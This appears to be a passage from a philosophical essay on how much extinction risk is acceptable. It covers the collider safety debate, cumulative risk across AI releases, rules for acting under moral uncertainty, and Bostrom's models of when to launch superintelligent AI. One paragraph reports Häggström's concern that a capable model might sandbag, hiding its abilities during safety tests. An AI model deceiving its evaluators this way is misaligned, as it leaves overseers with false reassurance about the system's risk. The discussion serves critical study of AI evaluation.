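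Kent multiplies this by a world population of six billion and gets 120 expected deaths. He thinks no government would have approved the experiment if it had been certain to kill exactly 120 people. The other group's most cautious assumptions gave a ceiling of 1 in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. That group had written in an earlier version that a ceiling of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", but removed the remark after Kent criticized it.

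These figures are upper bounds, and the true risk may well be zero. Both groups also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets don't exist. Kent argues that if an upper bound is our only reassurance, we should ask whether we would go ahead if the risk were that high.

To find a stricter limit, Kent starts from British policy on nuclear waste, which aims to keep the risk of serious harm to the most exposed group below one in a million per year. Such a group might contain about five people. Extinction would kill six billion, about a billion times as many, so he divides the limit by a billion and gets 10^-15 per year. To include future generations, he assumes that ten billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of 100 years. That makes 10^17 lives, ten million times the number alive at once, so the limit falls to 10^-22 per year. He thinks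 the acceptable risk should be well below these figures.

Tonn (2009), in *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction*, derives similarly strict numerical limits, all at or below 10^-20, from three obligations: to treat future generations fairly, to keep their options open, and to let humanity complete its unfinished business. The table compares the main figures.

| Limit on the chance of extinction | Proposed or reported by | Main premise |
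|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^-6 | Compton, according to Buck | Winning the war justifies some risk |
| 10^-9 per year | Supporters of the "asteroid test" | A new risk may be as large as the natural risk from asteroids |
| 1.6 × 10^-10 | Kent | A negligible risk must mean less than one expected death |
| 10^-15 per year | Kent | Expected deaths should stay within the nuclear-waste limit |
| 10^-20 | Tonn | We have obligations to future generations |
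| 10^-22 per year | Kent | The nuclear-waste limit should also cover future lives |

The gap between one in a million and 10^-22 comes from a factor of a billion for the number of people at risk now and a factor of ten million for later generations. Someone who takes a person-affecting view can reject the second factor. The first is also open to question, because a rule that limits the risk to each exposed person could allow the same one-in-a-million risk whether it affects five people or eight billion. Kent assumes that the limit should become stricter as more people are exposed, which is plausible for extinction but isn't part of the waste policy.

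The strictest limits also take no account of benefits. A 10^-15 risk of extinction shortens the life expectancy of a person with 40 years left by about a millionth of a second. Nearly any useful project would be worth that to people now alive. Kent admits that this objection is partly fair and that physics might one day save many future lives. But he points out that benefits can justify a risk without making it negligible, and the physicists had claimed that the risk from their work was negligible.

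The asteroid test has a different weakness. Kent, who estimates that an asteroid causes extinction with a probability of about 10^-8 to 10^-9 per year, doesn't see why a danger we can't avoid should excuse one we can. A limit like Tonn's also can't apply to the total chance of extinction, since the yearly risk from asteroids alone is about 100 billion times higher. It can only limit the risk that people add, or imply that we should already be acting to reduce the danger. Tonn and Stiefel (2014), in *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, consider which actions society should take when estimates exceed an acceptable limit.

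### Risks that accumulate

A limit must specify what it covers. Scott Aaronson's 2% could apply to all of AI development or to one new model, and Häggström warns against the second reading. If 2% were acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably also be acceptable for GPT-6 and for each new version of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. If the risks are independent, the chance of extinction after n releases is

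1 − 0.98^n.

If each release carries an independent 2% risk of extinction, the total risk is about 18% after 10 releases and first exceeds 50% after 35. To keep the total over 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.06%, or 1 in 1,700.

The risks from successive releases may not be independent. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a safety method used for every model is useless, in which case the first release would kill everyone. If we survive that release, the method works, and the total risk of extinction stays at 2% however many models follow. Survival is weaker evidence when each model is more capable than the last, because a method that controlled one system may fail on the next. The total could therefore lie anywhere between 2% and the total for independent 2% risks, or higher if the risk grows with each release.

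The collider debate contains the same mistake about how risk accumulates. The group that calculated a ceiling of 2 × 10^-8 on the chance that ten years of operation would destroy the Earth added that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. If the risk were at that ceiling, the chance of destroying the Earth over those 50 million ten-year periods would be about 63%.

### Errors in the calculation

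That group's mistake also illustrates a more general problem. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the improbable*, argue that when experts calculate a very low probability, they are really giving the probability of the event if their argument is sound. The overall risk is

(chance the argument is sound × calculated risk) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

Suppose experts calculate a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction if it is, the overall risk is about one in a million. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility of error, so a more precise calculation based on the same argument would barely change the total.

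This makes the strictest limits very hard to meet. If the risk is again 1 in 1,000 when the argument is flawed, the argument's chance of error must be below one in a trillion to keep the total risk below 10^-15. Few people would trust any argument that much. A second argument can help if it would still hold if the first failed, but Kent notes that the theoretical and observational arguments about the collider share some assumptions.

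However, an activity isn't dangerous just because the argument for its safety might be wrong. If the 1946 analysis had contained a mistake, the atmosphere would probably still not have ignited. We need some reason to think the danger would be substantial if the argument failed. Otherwise we would have to worry about everything we do, even crossing a street.

Häggström sees a parallel between the 1946 report and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that the model probably couldn't yet replicate itself and gather resources on its own, but added that further research was needed. Both reports made disaster seem unlikely without showing how unlikely it was.

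### Probabilities and capability levels

British nuclear-waste policy shows that a regulator can state an acceptable probability of harm, but AI developers have relied on capability levels instead. Under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which Häggström describes, OpenAI tests models in four areas and rates the risk in each as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The areas are cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. The highest rating determines what the company may do with the model. Anthropic and Google have similar frameworks. It is unclear whether any developer or regulator adopted a numerical limit on extinction risk from AI in 2025 or 2026.

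Capability levels have a practical advantage because developers can test whether a model can break into a computer network but can't measure its chance of causing extinction. But the levels leave out how likely the model is to use its abilities against people and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Two models could both be rated High even if one were a hundred times more likely to cause a catastrophe. A company can therefore follow its framework without saying how much extinction risk it considers acceptable.

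Häggström also doubts that the tests can show a model is safe. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet, and people kept discovering new abilities in GPT-4 for months after its release. A capable model might also hide its abilities during testing, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's later update of the framework lists sandbagging as a research topic, not as something the company tests for. If a model may be deceiving its testers, the chance that a reassuring result is wrong could be much larger than the risk the result suggests. Häggström concludes that developers should have to show that the risk is small before releasing a model.

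Kent recommends agreeing on limits on acceptable risk well before anyone proposes a dangerous experiment, and including experts with no stake in it. This would stop developers from choosing a limit after seeing the risk, though people would still disagree about what the limit should be. For AI, the limit would have to cover all developers together over a stated period, since a limit on each release would let the total risk rise with every new model.

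## Choosing when you do not know which evaluation is right

Suppose the action in the numerical case carries a 5% risk of extinction, refusing is safe, and success gives everyone 60 years of life instead of 40. On a person-affecting view that counts only people now alive, accepting is worth 17 more life-years per person than refusing (0.95 × 60 − 40). On a total view that also counts 960 life-years of later generations, accepting is worth 31 fewer (0.95 × 1,020 − 1,000). Someone who is 60% confident in the person-affecting view and 40% confident in the total view can calculate both results correctly and still not know whether to accept.

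People face the same difficulty over much smaller choices. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes Alice, who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

### Acting on the most credible view

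One rule is to act on the view you find most credible and ignore the others. Here it favours accepting, because you have 60% credence in the view that recommends it. The rule is easy to apply, and it does not require you to compare how much a loss matters on one view with how much a gain matters on another.

However, its verdict depends on how we count views. Person-affecting views differ over whose interests matter. If someone divides their 60% equally among three versions that all favour accepting, each gets 20%, and the total view becomes the most credible at 40%. The rule now favours refusing, although the person still has 60% of their belief in views that favour accepting.

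In *Why maximize expected choice-worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) call this rule My Favorite Theory and argue against it. They also reject My Favorite Option, the rule of choosing the option most likely to be right. This rule avoids the counting problem because it adds up the belief behind each option, but it still ignores how much better one option is than another.

An example from MacAskill and colleagues shows why that matters. Susan, a doctor, has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a human called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. She thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare has no moral value and that it matters as much as a human's. The table shows the value of each option under each view.

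| Option | Chimpanzee welfare has no value | Chimpanzee welfare counts fully |
|---|---|---|
| Give all of the drug to Anne | 50 | 50 |
| Split it | 49 | 98 |
| Give all of it to Charlotte | 0 | 100 |

Susan should surely split the drug, which is almost the best option on both views. But neither rule would select it, because it is not the best option on either view.

A similar compromise may be available in the extinction case, such as a more limited AI system that would give people 55 years of life at a 1.5% risk of extinction. Compared with refusing, accepting this system would be worth 14.2 more life-years on the person-affecting view and only 0.2 fewer on the total view. Someone who follows either rule would still choose the original system at a 5% risk.

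### Averaging over the views

A moral theory's choiceworthiness score for an option measures how strongly the theory favours it. To find an option's expected choiceworthiness, multiply each theory's score by your degree of belief in the theory and add the results. If refusing scores zero on both views, accepting scores

0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × (−31) = −2.2,

so we should refuse. The limited system scores 0.6 × 14.2 − 0.4 × 0.2, or about 8.4, so we should choose it if we can.

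MacAskill and colleagues defend this as the default rule when the theories' scores are comparable. It extends the reasoning that led Jill to prescribe the safe drug when she didn't know which of the others would kill her patient. Susan doesn't know which moral view is right, and under averaging she should split the vial.

In the extinction case, averaging over the two views amounts to counting later generations at a discount. If c is the degree of belief in the total view and F is the number of life-years of later generations per living person, the break-even probability is

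p* = 20 / (60 + cF).

With c = 40% and F = 960, this is about 4.5%, just below the 5% risk.

### When a small belief decides everything

If the future is ten times larger, so that F is 9,600, accepting is still worth 17 more than refusing on the person-affecting view, but 463 less on the total view. Refusing then has the higher expected choiceworthiness if the degree of belief in the total view is above 17/480, or about 3.5%. In general, for a 5% risk, that belief must exceed 340/F, which is about 1 in 370,000 if later generations would have 125 million life-years per living person. The table shows the highest acceptable risk of extinction for several degrees of belief.

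| Belief in the total view | F = 960 | F = 9,600 | F = 125 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 29% | 13% | 0.0016% |
| 10% | 13% | 2% | 0.00016% |
| 40% | 4.5% | 0.5% | 0.00004% |

A theory that someone considers almost certainly false can determine what they should do, because so much is at stake if it is true. Philosophers call this the problem of fanaticism.

People can't easily avoid the problem by being very sure of their own view. MacAskill and colleagues cite research in which people who claimed to be 98% certain of something were wrong about 30% of the time. We can't check moral beliefs against the facts in this way, but we have little reason to think people judge their own reliability better in ethics than elsewhere. With F at 9,600, someone who is 98% sure of the person-affecting view would accept the 5% risk, but would have to refuse it if they lowered their confidence to 96% to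 allow for overconfidence.

Defenders of averaging can reply that high stakes should matter. We insure our houses against fires we don't expect, and a parent who slightly doubts that a toy is safe takes it away from the child. The reply seems right when we give the total view a 40% chance of being right, and perhaps at 3.5%, but it is much less convincing at 1 in 370,000.

The difficulty gets worse once we include other improbable theories. A view on which the lives of later generations are as bad as the total view takes them to be good would add 0.05F to the value of accepting, where the total view subtracts 0.05F. With F at 125 million, we should then refuse if our belief in the total view exceeds our belief in its opposite by more than 1 in 370,000, and accept otherwise, but nobody can measure their own moral beliefs that precisely.

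We could ignore any theory whose probability is below some cut-off, but this faces the same objections as ignoring improbable outcomes. A cut-off also does not help someone who gives the total view a 10% probability and thinks the future could be enormous.

### Giving every view equal stakes

Another reply is to rescale the theories so that the stakes are equal on all of them. With two options, we can set the difference in value between them to 1 on both views. Accepting then scores 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2, so we should accept. Making the future ten times larger doesn't change this score.

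With more options, there are several ways to equalise the stakes. MacAskill and colleagues discuss variance voting, which rescales the theories' scores to give each theory the same variance (the average squared distance of its scores from their mean). When the limited system is included, its weighted score is about 0.59, compared with −0.03 for accepting the 5% risk and −0.55 for refusing. Variance voting therefore selects this compromise, as averaging did.

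Equalising the stakes in each choice can give a trivial difference the same weight as a catastrophic one. Suppose an action would give every living person one extra day of life but deprive later generations of half of their 960 life-years. The action is a trivial improvement on the person-affecting view and a catastrophe on the total view. If both differences count as 1, someone with 60% belief in the person-affecting view should go ahead. This seems absurd if they think there is a 40% chance that the catastrophe matters.

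Adding an option that nobody would choose can also reverse the ranking of the others. Suppose the original choice between accepting the 5% risk and refusing it also included a scheme that takes 35 years from each living person and gives the same number to later generations. The scheme is much worse than refusing on the person-affecting view and exactly as good as refusing on the total view. It widens the spread of scores on the person-affecting view, so rescaling shrinks the 17-year advantage of accepting, and accepting now scores about 0.4 below refusing.

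We can avoid both problems by rescaling each theory once, over all the choices we might face. One extra day would then count for very little. But we would have to decide which choices to include, and a theory could again dominate when the stakes of a particular choice are far higher than usual by that theory's measure.

### A moral parliament

Bostrom has proposed that, instead of combining numbers, we imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to our belief in it. In our case, 60 delegates support the person-affecting view and 40 support the total view. If they only voted on whether to accept or refuse, the majority would win every time, so the model is more interesting if the delegates can bargain.

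The result depends on what happens if the delegates can't agree. Suppose they would then draw lots, with a 60% chance of accepting and a 40% chance of refusing. The lottery is worth 10.2 to the person-affecting delegates and −18.6 to the total-view delegates. Both groups prefer the limited system, which is worth 14.2 and −0.2 respectively, so they have reason to agree on it. But if failing to agree means refusing, the total-view delegates can reject any agreement to get the refusal they prefer, since even the limited system is slightly worse than refusing on their view.

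Delegates can also trade votes across decisions. Those who support the person-affecting view might give way on extinction risk in exchange for more spending on the diseases of people now alive. Each group of delegates would then have the most influence on the decisions where it has the most at stake, and nobody would have to put the different views' gains and losses on a common scale. But the delegates' bargaining power still depends on imaginary rules, and different rules lead to different decisions.

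Voting is also useful for theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option below it in a theory's ranking, then weights the points by how strongly we believe the theory. The person-affecting view ranks accepting first, the limited system second and refusing third, and the total view reverses this order. The table compares the results of several rules.

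| Rule | Accept 5% risk | Limited system | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most credible view | 17 | 14.2 | 0 | Accept |
| Borda rule | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Accept |
| Expected choiceworthiness | −2.2 | 8.4 | 0 | Limited system |
| Variance voting | −0.03 | 0.59 | −0.55 | Limited system |
| Bargaining, lottery if talks fail | | | | Limited system |
| Bargaining, refusal if talks fail | | | | Refuse |

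The Borda rule does not choose the compromise because it uses only rankings, which don't show that the compromise is nearly the best option on both views. We should use that information if we have it.

### Comparing units between theories

The score of −2.2 assumes that a life-year matters as much on the total view as on the person-affecting view. If it mattered less than about 82% as much on the total view, accepting would score above zero.

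The assumption seems natural because the two views agree about the remaining years of living people and differ only over whether to add the years of later generations. But we could also assume that the total amount of concern is the same on both views. If refusing is safe, the total view counts 1,000 life-years per living person and the other view counts 40, so each year would matter only a twenty-fifth as much on the total view, and accepting would clearly be right.

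A theory's own scores do not determine how they compare with another theory's scores. Multiplying all of a theory's scores by ten preserves every comparison within that theory, including statements such as "the gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C", but it can change how the options rank when we average across theories. Adding the same amount to all of a theory's scores does not change that ranking, because it raises every option's average equally. Averaging therefore requires the theories to share a common unit, but not a common zero.

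Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) point out in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty* that such comparisons are easier to justify between similar theories, such as egalitarian theories that differ only in how bad they take inequality to be. The two views in our case are fairly similar in this sense. Someone uncertain between total welfare and a duty to obey God would have far less basis for a comparison.

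Carr (2020), in *Normative uncertainty without theories*, tries to avoid comparing theories altogether. Carr represents values *de dicto*, roughly as "whatever is in fact valuable", and generalises expected utility theory to them. MacAskill and colleagues instead choose a rule according to what can be compared in each case. This makes sense because a rule that always required a common unit would give no answer in many real decisions, while ignoring a common unit where one exists would waste information.

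### Theories that forbid

Some moral views mainly prohibit actions rather than score them. In an example from Dietrich and Jabarian, a health authority is certain that compulsory vaccination would improve people's health but unsure whether it may override the wishes of those who refuse. Similarly, someone may have some credence in the view that nobody may impose a risk of extinction without consent.

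One way to include such a view is to turn the prohibition into a penalty. Jabarian (2023), in *Opérationnaliser l’incertitude morale*, imagines that Ann owns two grams of a medicine and needs both to recover from a disease. Bob and Claire have the same disease but need only one gram each. Each cure is worth 2. A utilitarian scores leaving the medicine with Ann at 2 and confiscating it to cure Bob and Claire at 4. A rival theory that also respects property subtracts 4 for confiscation, which leaves a score of 0.

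We can do the same with consent. Suppose someone is 90% confident in the person-affecting view and 10% confident in a view that differs only by adding a penalty W for imposing the risk without consent. Accepting the 5% risk then scores 17 − 0.1W, so they should refuse if W exceeds 170 life-years per living person. It is hard to say where the figure for W should come from. We would also have to decide whether a 5% chance of killing someone carries a twentieth of the penalty for certainly killing them, which is the earlier difficulty with rights and probabilities.

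Many defenders of consent would object to any finite penalty, since it implies that a large enough benefit could outweigh the violation. But an infinite penalty rules out the action even if we think the prohibition has only a one-in-a-billion chance of being correct. If another theory places an infinite penalty on letting people die when we could try to save them, both options have infinitely bad scores and we can't compare them.

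We could also treat the view as a ranking, with permitted actions above forbidden ones, and use a voting rule. This prevents the prohibition from dominating, but it doesn't distinguish a minor wrong from a grave one. A finite penalty seems the least bad choice for someone who thinks some violations are worse than others, as nearly everyone does.

### Whether to be cautious about values too

The averaging described so far is risk-neutral about uncertainty over values. A risk-averse person may wonder whether they should be equally cautious about the chance that their moral view is wrong.

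Dietrich and Jabarian compare two options. The first has a certain outcome, worth 4 under one moral theory and 0 under another, and the two theories are equally likely to be correct. The second has two equally likely outcomes, one worth 4 and the other worth 0 under both theories. Both theories are risk-averse, so under each of them the second option is worth only 1, below its average of 2. The standard way of calculating expected choiceworthiness averages each option's value across the theories. This gives 2 for the first option and 1 for the second, so it lowers an option's score for uncertainty about the outcome but not for uncertainty about which theory is correct.

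Dietrich and Jabarian show that there are other ways to take an expected value.

| Attitude | Value is uncertain | Outcome is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious about facts only (the standard rule) | 2 | 1 |
| Neutral about both | 2 | 2 |
| Cautious about both | 1 | 1 |
| Cautious about values only | 1 | 2 |

They prove that all versions agree only if we are certain that an option's value is the expected value of its outcome. So anyone who gives some credence to the kind of risk aversion Buchak describes has to choose among the versions.

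Dietrich and Jabarian leave that choice open in their 2021 paper. In a 2018 working paper of the same title, they conditionally defend caution about both, because it respects people's beliefs about the right attitude to risk instead of imposing another. Jabarian argues for the same conclusion using the medicine example, with a second drug as an alternative to confiscation. This drug would cure Bob and let Ann keep her own medicine, but it has a 50% chance of a terrible side effect. Both theories value this option at 4 if all goes well and 0 if it doesn't. Confiscation also has an even chance of being worth 4 or 0, because of the doubt about property. Jabarian sees no reason for someone who is sure that caution is correct to be cautious about the drug but neutral about the confiscation.

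One possible reason is that only the drug puts anyone in danger. The doubt about confiscation doesn't change what will happen to Ann, Bob or Claire. Buchak's argument that we owe a stronger justification to people who end up badly off supports caution about what happens to people, but it does not obviously extend to our own chance of being mistaken about ethics.

The extinction case raises another problem. Suppose someone is certain that squared weights are the right attitude to risk, and still has 60% belief in the person-affecting view and 40% in the total view. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

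| Attitude | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Neutral about both | 4.5% |
| Cautious about facts only | 2.3% |
| Cautious about both, extinction set at 0 on both views | 4.8% |
| Cautious about both, refusing set at 0 on both views | 2.3% |

If extinction is 0 on both views, refusing is worth 40 on one view and 1,000 on the other. Refusing is then a gamble on which view is true, and a cautious person gives less weight to the chance that it is worth 1,000, which makes accepting look better. If refusing is 0 on both views, only accepting is a gamble on which view is true, and caution counts against it. The standard rule gives 2.3% either way. Extending caution to uncertainty about values therefore requires us to compare absolute levels of value between theories as well as units, and we know even less about how to compare levels.

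### Uncertainty about the right attitude to risk

People can also be unsure how cautious to be. For example, someone who counts only people now alive might face a 25% risk of extinction, with success worth 60 years. They are 60% confident that they should be risk-neutral and 40% confident that they should be cautious, which here means squaring the probability of success. Accepting scores 0.75 × 60 − 40 = +5 on the neutral view and 0.75² × 60 − 40 = −6.25 on the cautious one.

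The average is +0.5, which favours accepting. But averaging is itself a neutral way to treat the doubt. A cautious method starts from −6.25 and gives the improvement of 11.25 a weight of 0.6², or 0.36. The result is −2.2, which favours refusing. They need a further rule to choose between these methods, and they may doubt that rule too, which could lead to an infinite regress.

Sometimes the regress is harmless. The table applies the same 60% and 40% beliefs again at each step.

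| Step | Neutral method | Cautious method |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh the risk of extinction | +5 | −6.25 |
| Combine those two scores | +0.5 | −2.2 |
| Combine the new scores | −0.58 | −1.23 |

By the last row, both methods favour refusing. Any later combination must lie between −0.58 and −1.23, so the person can stop and refuse. The gap between the methods also shrinks by about three-quarters at each step.

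This works only because the methods share a numerical scale and the person's beliefs stay the same. Someone who also has some belief in My Favorite Theory has no obvious number to enter for it. In practice, people eventually have to act on a rule they haven't fully justified.

Critics can use the regress to argue against having any special rule for moral uncertainty, but the same argument would apply to ordinary risk. They reason that if doubts about morality require a special rule, so do doubts about that rule, and it would be simpler to do whatever the correct moral theory requires. People also disagree about how to weigh chances, yet nobody concludes from this that Jill should ignore the chance of killing her patient.

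### Whether moral uncertainty should guide action at all

The philosopher Brian Weatherson has argued that what we ought to do depends on the facts, our evidence about them and the true moral theory, but not on how confident we are in false ones. One of his objections, which MacAskill and colleagues consider the strongest against their position, is that a good person cares about helping the needy and keeping promises, whereas someone who hedges between moral theories seems to have a fetish for doing the right thing as such.

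Elizabeth Harman objects that if we ought to act on our moral beliefs, a person who tortures or kills out of sincere belief in a terrible moral view seems to do what they ought to do, or at least to have an excuse. Harman thinks this person is fully to blame, since moral mistakes do not excuse people in the way that factual mistakes can. Weatherson uses the opposite case of Huckleberry Finn, whom we admire for helping his friend Jim escape slavery out of compassion, even though Huck believes he is doing wrong.

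In reply to the charge of fetishism, MacAskill and colleagues argue that a good person cares both about doing what is right and about what makes it right. Somebody who becomes convinced that an action is wrong should start to care about whatever makes it wrong, but a person with no concern for rightness would have no motive to change. They also distinguish whether someone's choices fit their moral beliefs from whether those beliefs are true. Similarly, a person deceived by an evil demon may reason perfectly and still know almost nothing. This distinction answers much of Harman's objection, because we can grant that the sincere torturer acts consistently with his beliefs and still condemn what he does.

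The strongest evidence that moral uncertainty matters comes from simple cases. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally and thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, but isn't sure. She loses nothing by choosing the risotto and avoids a possible wrong, so ordering the foie gras seems to be some kind of mistake, even if animals turn out not to matter. Weatherson can deny this, but he then has to explain why Jane's carelessness is not a fault.

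He also concedes that we may avoid an action because it might be cowardly or might violate the golden rule. These are specific moral concerns rather than a general concern with rightness. Someone who hesitates over a 5% risk of extinction usually has a specific concern too. They wonder whether it would be a terrible loss if all later generations never lived. They can worry about that loss without fetishizing rightness, so the charge of fetishism gives them no reason to stop worrying.

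## Waiting, learning and deciding together

Someone who can't decide whether to accept a risk of extinction may be able to put the decision off. If they refuse today, they can usually still accept later, but if they accept and humanity dies out, nobody can undo the choice. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". It can make waiting better than either accepting now or refusing for good.

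### A decision tree for moral learning

Suppose the action in the numerical case carries a 4% risk and refusing is safe. We are 60% confident in the person-affecting view and 40% confident in the total view, which also counts 960 life-years of later generations for each living person. Accepting gives 17.6 more life-years per living person than refusing on the person-affecting view, and 20.8 fewer on the total view. Suppose ten years of argument would settle which view is right. If we then accept, the delay will have lost 2 life-years per living person, because some people die in the meantime.

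- Accept now: 0.6 × 17.6 − 0.4 × 20.8 = 2.2
- Refuse for good: 0
- Wait ten years, then choose: 0.6 × 15.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 9.4
  - 60% chance that the person-affecting view is right: accept, worth 17.6 − 2 = 15.6
  - 40% chance that the total view is right: refuse, worth 0

Accepting now beats refusing for good, but waiting beats both because it removes the 40% chance of acting on the wrong view.

Learning about facts works the same way. Someone who counts only people now alive might think there is a 60% chance that the risk is 4% and a 40% chance that it is 68%. Accepting would be worth 17.6 or −20.8, as before, and waiting for a reliable test would again be worth 9.4.

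Waiting helps only if we might choose differently afterwards. At a risk of 1%, accepting is better on both views, so ten years of moral argument would lose 2 life-years per person without changing the decision. Waiting can be worthwhile even if the argument won't settle the question. Suppose it will leave the person with either 80% or 40% belief in the person-affecting view, with equal probability. They would accept in the first case and refuse in the second, and waiting is worth about 4, still more than the 2.2 from accepting now. If their belief will only move to 65% or 55%, waiting is worth about 1.1, so they should accept now.

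Moral learning is harder to recognize than factual learning. If in ten years people care less about later generations, they may have found better arguments, or companies that want to launch may have persuaded them. Only better arguments would be a reason to have waited. Refusing is also irreversible for the roughly 620 million people who would die during a ten-year wait at the present rate of 170,000 deaths a day.

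### How long to wait for a safer launch

Bostrom asks how long people now alive should wait for safety research to reduce the risk, leaving moral learning aside. In his launch-or-never model, launching could raise life expectancy even at a risk of 97%. His model of delay also allows launching later at a lower risk.

Before launch, each person has a constant yearly death rate m₀ of 1/40. After a successful launch the rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. If the risk of extinction is p₀ today and safety work reduces it at a rate r, a launch after t years carries a risk of p₀e^(−rt). Life expectancy is then

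E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁.

The first term is the expected number of years lived while waiting. The second is the chance of surviving the wait, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that success brings.

To find the best moment, consider what one more year of waiting does. If the risk is 50% and falls by a tenth each year, another year removes about 5 percentage points of risk. It also brings a 2.5% chance of dying before a launch that has an even chance of success, which is a loss of about 1.25 points. Waiting is clearly worth it. As the risk falls, each further year removes less of it, and the gain and the loss balance when the risk reaches

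(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

Here that is about 19%, after 9.4 years. The table combines the launch risks from this formula with waiting times from Bostrom's tables.

| Yearly fall in risk | Launch when risk reaches | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% | Start at 50%, years discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14.3 years | 29.1 years |
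| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress favour an early launch. When the risk falls by only 1% a year, waiting another year removes half a point from a 50% risk but does harm equivalent to 1.25 points, so people gain nothing by waiting. When it falls by 90% a year, it drops from 50% to about 1% in twenty months, leaving little risk for further waiting to remove. Long waits are justified at rates in between, when the risk falls slowly but still fast enough to make the delay worthwhile.

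Discounting later years lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the extra years that success would bring. At 3% a year, success is less than twice as good as ordinary life instead of 35 times as good. But if success also makes life much better, discounting shortens the wait, because impatient people want the better life sooner. If each year after success is twice as good as a year now, and a 50% risk falls by a tenth each year, a 3% discount rate shortens the best wait from 9.2 years to 6.7.

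These are averages, and individuals would choose very different dates. With the same 50% risk, falling by a tenth each year, and no discounting, someone with a life expectancy of 5 years should want an immediate launch, while someone with a life expectancy of 75 years should want to wait nearly 15 years. Bostrom notes that giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier launch, because sick and old people have the least to lose and can't wait for better odds.

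### Pausing when there is something to test

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore distinguishes a first phase, before such a system exists, from a second phase, in which progress starts very fast and gradually slows. He sums up the best plan in many of his scenarios as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching the second phase quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years.

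Bostrom also models safety tests. Nobody knows the system's risk at the start of the second phase, and seven levels from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by a fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%. The best plan is then a rule for responding to results, with no fixed launch date. He stresses that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing and able to act on the results. The same condition applied to moral learning in the decision tree.

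### What the model of delay counts and leaves out

The main harm from delay in the model is that people die before the launch. Bostrom adds that AI systems just short of superintelligence might spread biological weapons or help start a war, which would make waiting more dangerous. Better medicine would make waiting safer. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years with the same risk of death as waiting less than ten years now.

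The model uses one evaluation from beginning to end, so it can't represent learning about values. In the model, a test can change the estimate of the risk but not the worth of a later generation or the importance of consent. Bostrom told critics that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting stance as the whole truth and that it might be one caucus in a moral parliament.

When to launch depends heavily on the choice of evaluation. A critic responding to *The go/no-go model is not meant to show...*, which denies that the launch-or-never calculation makes a 97% risk acceptable, points out that if a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, we would launch under Bostrom's model with a 32% risk remaining and a life expectancy of 774 years. Waiting 50 years would reduce the risk to about 4%, but also the life expectancy of people now alive to about 414 years. Someone who cares about later generations would consider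 that loss small compared with the reduction in risk.

We can work out how long such a person should wait. Suppose the future is so large that only humanity's survival matters, and that humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would remove. If the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when that risk has fallen to 0.9%, compared with 9.4 years on the person-affecting view.

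If refusing were safe and people could only launch today or never, the person-affecting view would accept a 50% risk and the total view would reject it. If they can wait, both views favour waiting for the next nine years, with or without the yearly danger from other causes. That agreement depends on safety work continuing to reduce the risk. It also depends on judging by the average person's interests, since somebody with a year to live would gain nothing from the wait.

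### Two methods for normative uncertainty

People who agree to wait need a way to use the time. Taebi and colleagues propose two methods for decisions about risk. The first, wide reflective equilibrium, comes from Rawls and the philosopher Norman Daniels. It involves beliefs at three levels: judgements about particular cases, the principles that seem to underlie them, and general moral theories.

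Investigators ask what each theory implies for the decision at hand, which tends to expose theoretical disagreements and different readings of concepts such as justice. They also study the public debate and interview the people involved to find out how they reached their judgements. They then look for conflicts between the theories and the judgements, revise whatever seems least secure, and repeat the process until the beliefs fit together.

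Suppose a group of citizens rejects a 30% risk of extinction in exchange for 20 more years of life. Its members also believe that a gamble is acceptable if it raises average life expectancy, a principle that permits any risk up to 33%. They have to give up either the judgement or the principle. They might decide that later generations count too. But if the future is very large, this could lower the maximum acceptable risk to about 1 in 6 million, which some members may find far too strict. They could then return to the theory and ask whether the value of additional future lives grows without limit.

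No level automatically overrides the others, so theories and strong judgements about cases can each count against the other. This is sensible because few people are certain enough of the total view to accept everything it implies. But a group can reach equilibrium by keeping its prejudices and adjusting its principles to fit them, and two groups may each reach a coherent position and still disagree. Taebi and colleagues accept that the method is no panacea, but think it can help people identify normative uncertainty and sometimes respond to it.

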